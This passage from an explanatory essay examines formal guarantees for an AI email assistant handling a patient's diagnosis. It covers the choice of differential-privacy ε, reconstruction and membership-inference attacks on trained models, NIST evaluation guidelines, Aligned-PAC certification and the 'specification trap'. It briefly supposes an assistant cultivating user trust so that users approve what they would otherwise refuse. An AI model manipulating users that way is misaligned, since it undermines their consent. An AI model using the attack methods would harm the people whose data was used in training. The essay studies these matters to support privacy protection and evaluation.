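Even so, the guarantee can greatly reduce what testing has to cover. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 messages a month, and 50 of them require Alice's medical record. As before, 3,000 clean runs across all kinds of messages show only that the leak rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean one leak a month. If the harness keeps the record out of the other 950 messages, a tester can use all 3,000 runs on the kinds of messages that need it, and the same clean result would then mean at most about one leak in 20 months.

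To prove a guarantee, developers must also write down their assumptions, such as which fields reveal the diagnosis. They can budget a bound like ε across many emails. The main objections are that proofs cover whatever is easy to define, that their bounds may be too loose to matter, that they make systems less useful, and that people think they guarantee more than they do.

### What a large ε still rules out

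Many developers use values of ε that seem too large to protect anyone. In an example from Damien Desfontaines's blog posts on differential privacy, an attacker starts out 10% sure of something about a person. At ε = 7, the output could make the attacker more than 99% sure.

Whether such an ε is too large depends on the secret. Che and colleagues turn their bound on extraction into a rule for choosing ε. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of naming the secret in one guess without the model, m the number of guesses, and τ the highest acceptable chance of success, which can be at most 50%. With δ = 0, the guarantee is strong enough if

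ε ≤ ln(τ / (m · κ)).

The table gives the largest ε that keeps the attacker's chance of success at or below 10%, if the secret appears in only one training record.

| Secret | Best single guess without the model | Largest ε, one guess | Largest ε, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 20.7 | 16.1 |
| Random four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Alice's diagnosis | 1 in 20 | 0.7 | None |

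Photographs contain far more information than account numbers, so they can tolerate an even larger ε. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct it from the finished model. They measure privacy by ρ, the parameter of a variant of differential privacy, which limits what the model reveals about one record to ρ nats. A ρ of about 1 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the record consists of d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, their bound implies that the attacker's average squared error is at least

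exp(−2ρ/d)

times the error of someone who always guesses the average.

A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If they were independent, a ρ of 100 would leave the attacker with at least 94% of the error of a blind guess. This would rule out an accurate reconstruction by any attack, known or unknown. The corresponding ε is about 168, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 10⁷³, so the guarantee would seem worthless to someone who looked only at ε.

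Pixels in real pictures are not independent, which weakens the protection. If the pictures vary in only s independent directions, s replaces d in the bound. With s = 20, a ρ of 100 guarantees only that the error is at least 0.005% of a blind guess's error. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also describe an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above d, so the bound cannot be much too pessimistic for linear regression. A diagnosis from a list of 1,000 contains at most 6.9 nats, so a ρ of 7 would allow the model to reveal it completely.

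Preventing reconstruction does not hide whether a record was in the training data, which an attacker may be able to tell once ρ is well above 1. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) also concludes that preventing reconstruction can be much easier than hiding membership. Membership hardly matters for a collection of cat pictures, but if the hospital trains a model only on letters from its cancer ward, anyone who learns that Alice's letter was among them learns that she has cancer.

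Real attackers usually know much less than the definition of differential privacy assumes. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, 2024) argues that a large ε often gives strong protection against such attackers. At ε = 7.5, a worst-case attacker who starts at even odds could correctly judge whether a record is in the dataset up to 99.9% of the time. But for one standard mechanism and certain populations, an attacker who is uncertain about the other records can be right at most 52.5% of the time.

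Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also cite experiments by Aerni and others in which private training with budgets well above 1,000 could resist membership attacks better than defenses that have no formal proof. At that level the usual bound on membership attacks rules out almost nothing, so the protection must come from the clipping and noise themselves. This is a good reason to use private training, but unlike the bound on reconstruction, the result depends on which attacks the researchers tried.

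### Checking a claim of differential privacy

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023 draft, finalized by NIST in March 2025) arranges the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid. The top contains ε and the unit of privacy (such as one letter or one person), the middle contains the correctness of the algorithm and its code, and the bottom contains questions about who can access the data and whom the developer trusts. Each part depends on those beneath it. For example, if someone steals the hospital's letters, the model's ε no longer matters.

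The draft describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation. Comparing values of ε also requires attention to δ, because the same guarantee of ρ = 0.1 can be stated as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could therefore advertise the smaller ε without improving privacy.

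Near and Darais think the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε. They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. An attacker wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. A guarantee that protects only single purchases offers little protection against the attacker learning this, because the two possibilities differ by more than 170 purchases.

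They recommend starting from a possible harm and writing down the two situations an attacker would want to tell apart. The guarantee applies directly only if the datasets for those situations are neighbors. For the hospital, the two situations might be that Alice has lymphoma and that she has a broken leg. If ten letters mention her illness, a guarantee for each letter does not directly cover this harm.

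This exercise partly answers the objection that proofs cover only what is easy to define, because it exposes a mismatch between the definition and the harm before anyone relies on the proof. Fixing the mismatch is harder, since protecting everything about one person requires more noise than protecting one letter.

### Cost and misplaced confidence

How much a guarantee reduces usefulness depends on the task. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealized learner that sees random sentences from an unknown source. For any fixed ε, privacy does not slow the rate at which the learner's errors shrink if it only has to choose the best-fitting language from a list. If it has to produce a new valid sentence, a guarantee with δ = 0 can require about 1/ε times as many examples when ε is below 1, or roughly ten times as many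 at ε = 0.1.

This second result assumes that the learner is told in advance how far it must search to rule out a wrong language. Otherwise, privacy can slow learning much more, though a suitable positive δ removes the slowdown. The theory does not account for computing time or analyze DP-SGD. VaultGemma's low score on general-knowledge questions is therefore better evidence of how much private training reduces performance today, though the theory gives some reason to think that part of this loss may be avoidable.

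Li and colleagues warn that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review, though they give no case where this has happened. Such a guarantee does not address fairness or the safety of the model's output. They recommend auditing privacy and usefulness from end to end and adding other safeguards.

There is better evidence that people lack the information to judge such guarantees. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *We Need a Standard* that organizations often do not fully disclose the guarantees of their deployed systems, which can mislead people about how strong the protection is. They propose a standard privacy label. A label would help a hospital compare vendors, but it would need to state what is protected as well as ε. Otherwise the hospital could buy a model with ε = 1 for its training data and assume that the guarantee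 also covers the records its staff paste into prompts.

If a guarantee leads a developer to skip the tests of the insurance claim, Alice may be worse off than with no guarantee. That is an objection to how the developer used the proof, but a company should still consider it when deciding how to advertise a guarantee.

### A guarantee over many requirements

Privacy is only one part of what people want from an assistant. Some researchers hope to extend formal guarantees to the rest, while others doubt that any fixed specification can capture it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose Aligned-PAC learning, which extends a standard theory of how well a model's performance on sampled examples carries over to new ones and replaces a single training goal with many separate requirements.

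Each requirement has a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. One requirement for Alice's assistant could use emails to employers about medical leave as its examples, give a loss of 1 to any email that reveals the diagnosis and 0 to any other, and set τ at 1%. A distribution T over requirements determines how often each one comes up. For a model h, the quantity to minimize is the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement,

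Pr[average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

The thresholds prevent good performance in one area from hiding failure in another. In the paper's driving example, a model that imitates human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads can score better on average than a rival that handles rare hazards much better. Under Aligned-PAC, avoiding hazards can be a separate requirement.

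Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many tests a simple certificate needs. To check that at most 5% of requirements are violated by more than five percentage points, a tester draws 120 requirements at random and runs 139 fresh examples for each, or 16,680 in total. The model passes only if its measured loss is within the threshold for every requirement. A model that is worse than the certificate allows has at most a 5% chance of passing.

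A good model can easily fail this test. With a threshold of 1%, two leaks in 139 emails are enough to fail a requirement. If the assistant leaked in 0.1% of emails for each of the 120 requirements, it would still fail at least one of them about 65% of the time. Reducing the margin from five percentage points to 0.1 would also require about 347,000 examples per requirement. If the developer changes the model after a failure, certifying the new version requires a new set of independently drawn tests.

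Noninterference could supply some of the requirements. For example, the loss could be the total variation distance between the model's next-token probabilities under two diagnoses. A tester with the weights can calculate this distance directly. But the certificate would limit only the average distance over sampled prompts, whereas noninterference covers every prompt.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly increases the weight of the requirements a model violates. It provably satisfies all the training requirements if some model can meet them by some margin and each round of training finds a good enough model. No one has yet established when this guarantee extends to requirements outside the training set.

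All these guarantees are relative to T, so somebody still has to choose the requirements and their weights. If most of the 120 requirements are variations on politeness, a certificate that allows 5% to fail could allow every requirement about health information to fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but they note that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test.

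### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not determine what they ought to choose. Alice may approve an email because she agrees with it or because she is in a hurry, and the record of her approval is the same.
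- Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure. A system can keep several goals separate, but it still has to choose one action, and that choice favors some values over others.
- Capable systems change the world in which people wrote the specification. Spizzirri's example is consent, which once meant explicit approval. If an assistant earns a user's trust because trusting users are easier to assist, the user may approve things they would otherwise have refused.

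Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices records their conflicts without resolving them. Keeping several goals separate does not help if their meaning changes. The trap arises when a specification is closed, meaning it no longer changes in response to the process it governs. Spizzirri does not claim to prove that every closed specification must fail, and accepts that one is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

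The argument is much stronger against a formula for all human values than against a bound on one email. Someone who requires that the email not depend on the diagnosis has a particular purpose and can defend or withdraw the requirement. They don't have to infer Alice's values from her behavior or rank privacy against everything else she cares about.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, show how a formal system can leave room for disagreement. Their program compares possible actions by checking which ethical properties each one violates, starting with the highest priority. In their example, preventing serious harm has priority over privacy, so the program would disclose confidential information in an emergency. Another institution could change the order without changing the program. If two actions violate the same properties at every level, the program reports that the rules do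 not determine which to choose, and a person can decide.

Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can still be wrong if the system misdescribes the situation, for example by classifying "for personal reasons" as a phrase that never reveals anything. Their guarantees, like those of Aligned-PAC, hold only relative to a chosen specification.

An exact specification can also change over time. The dated list of norms for Alice's assistant, with a body that reviews new cases, is not closed in Spizzirri's sense. Revising it is fairly easy when a harness enforces it. For example, the noninterference theorem for LLMbda holds for any choice of labels, so changing who may read the diagnosis does not require a new proof. But changing a norm that developers trained into the weights requires more training and testing.

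This reply gets weaker as the assistant gains autonomy. If the assistant can choose its own tasks, create new tools and negotiate with other agents, new kinds of disclosure may appear faster than people can review them. The harness's theorem would remain true, but it would cover a shrinking share of the ways Alice's diagnosis could reach her employer.

### Six questions about Alice's assistant

Anyone who has to rely on a guarantee can ask the same six questions about it. The table applies them to four guarantees a developer might offer Alice.

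| Question | Private training on hospital letters, ε = 2 per letter | Harness that withholds the diagnosis from the email | Decoding rule with a total ε of 4.2 per email | Certificate from 120 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What object does it cover? | The training algorithm | The program around the model | The policy under one decoding rule | One fixed model, on average |
| Against which observer? | Anyone with the weights or access to the model | The employer who reads the email | The employer who reads one email | Whoever sees the outputs that the tests score |
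| Under which assumptions? | Only one letter mentions her diagnosis | No other field or tool reveals it | The bound covers every passage that reveals it | Real requests resemble the tests |
| Can anyone check them? | Only with access to the training data and code | Largely, from the code and the records | The code, yes; the passages, only in part | Only in part |
| Is the bound informative? | Barely: a 5% guess could rise to 37% | Yes: ε = 0 if the dates stay fixed | Barely: a 5% suspicion could rise to 78% | For common failures, but not rare ones |
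| What remains uncovered? | Her record in the prompt | The claim, and what the dates suggest | Later emails and the claim | Missing requirements and rare prompts |

For the email, the developer should rely mainly on the harness, and the decoding rule then adds little. Private training is still worthwhile if the hospital's letters contain account numbers, but it doesn't justify letting the model see Alice's record.

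None of the four guarantees limits how much of Alice's medical history the assistant includes in the insurance claim. The certificate could cover this if its requirements included such a limit, but somebody would first have to decide how much the insurer needs. The developer should focus most of the testing on this, and Alice should read the draft before it goes out.

The answers can change even when the model does not. If Alice's employer starts asking for a doctor's note, the email may need information that the harness withholds. The developer loses the guarantee by giving the model the whole record again, but can keep it by attaching a note that states only the dates.
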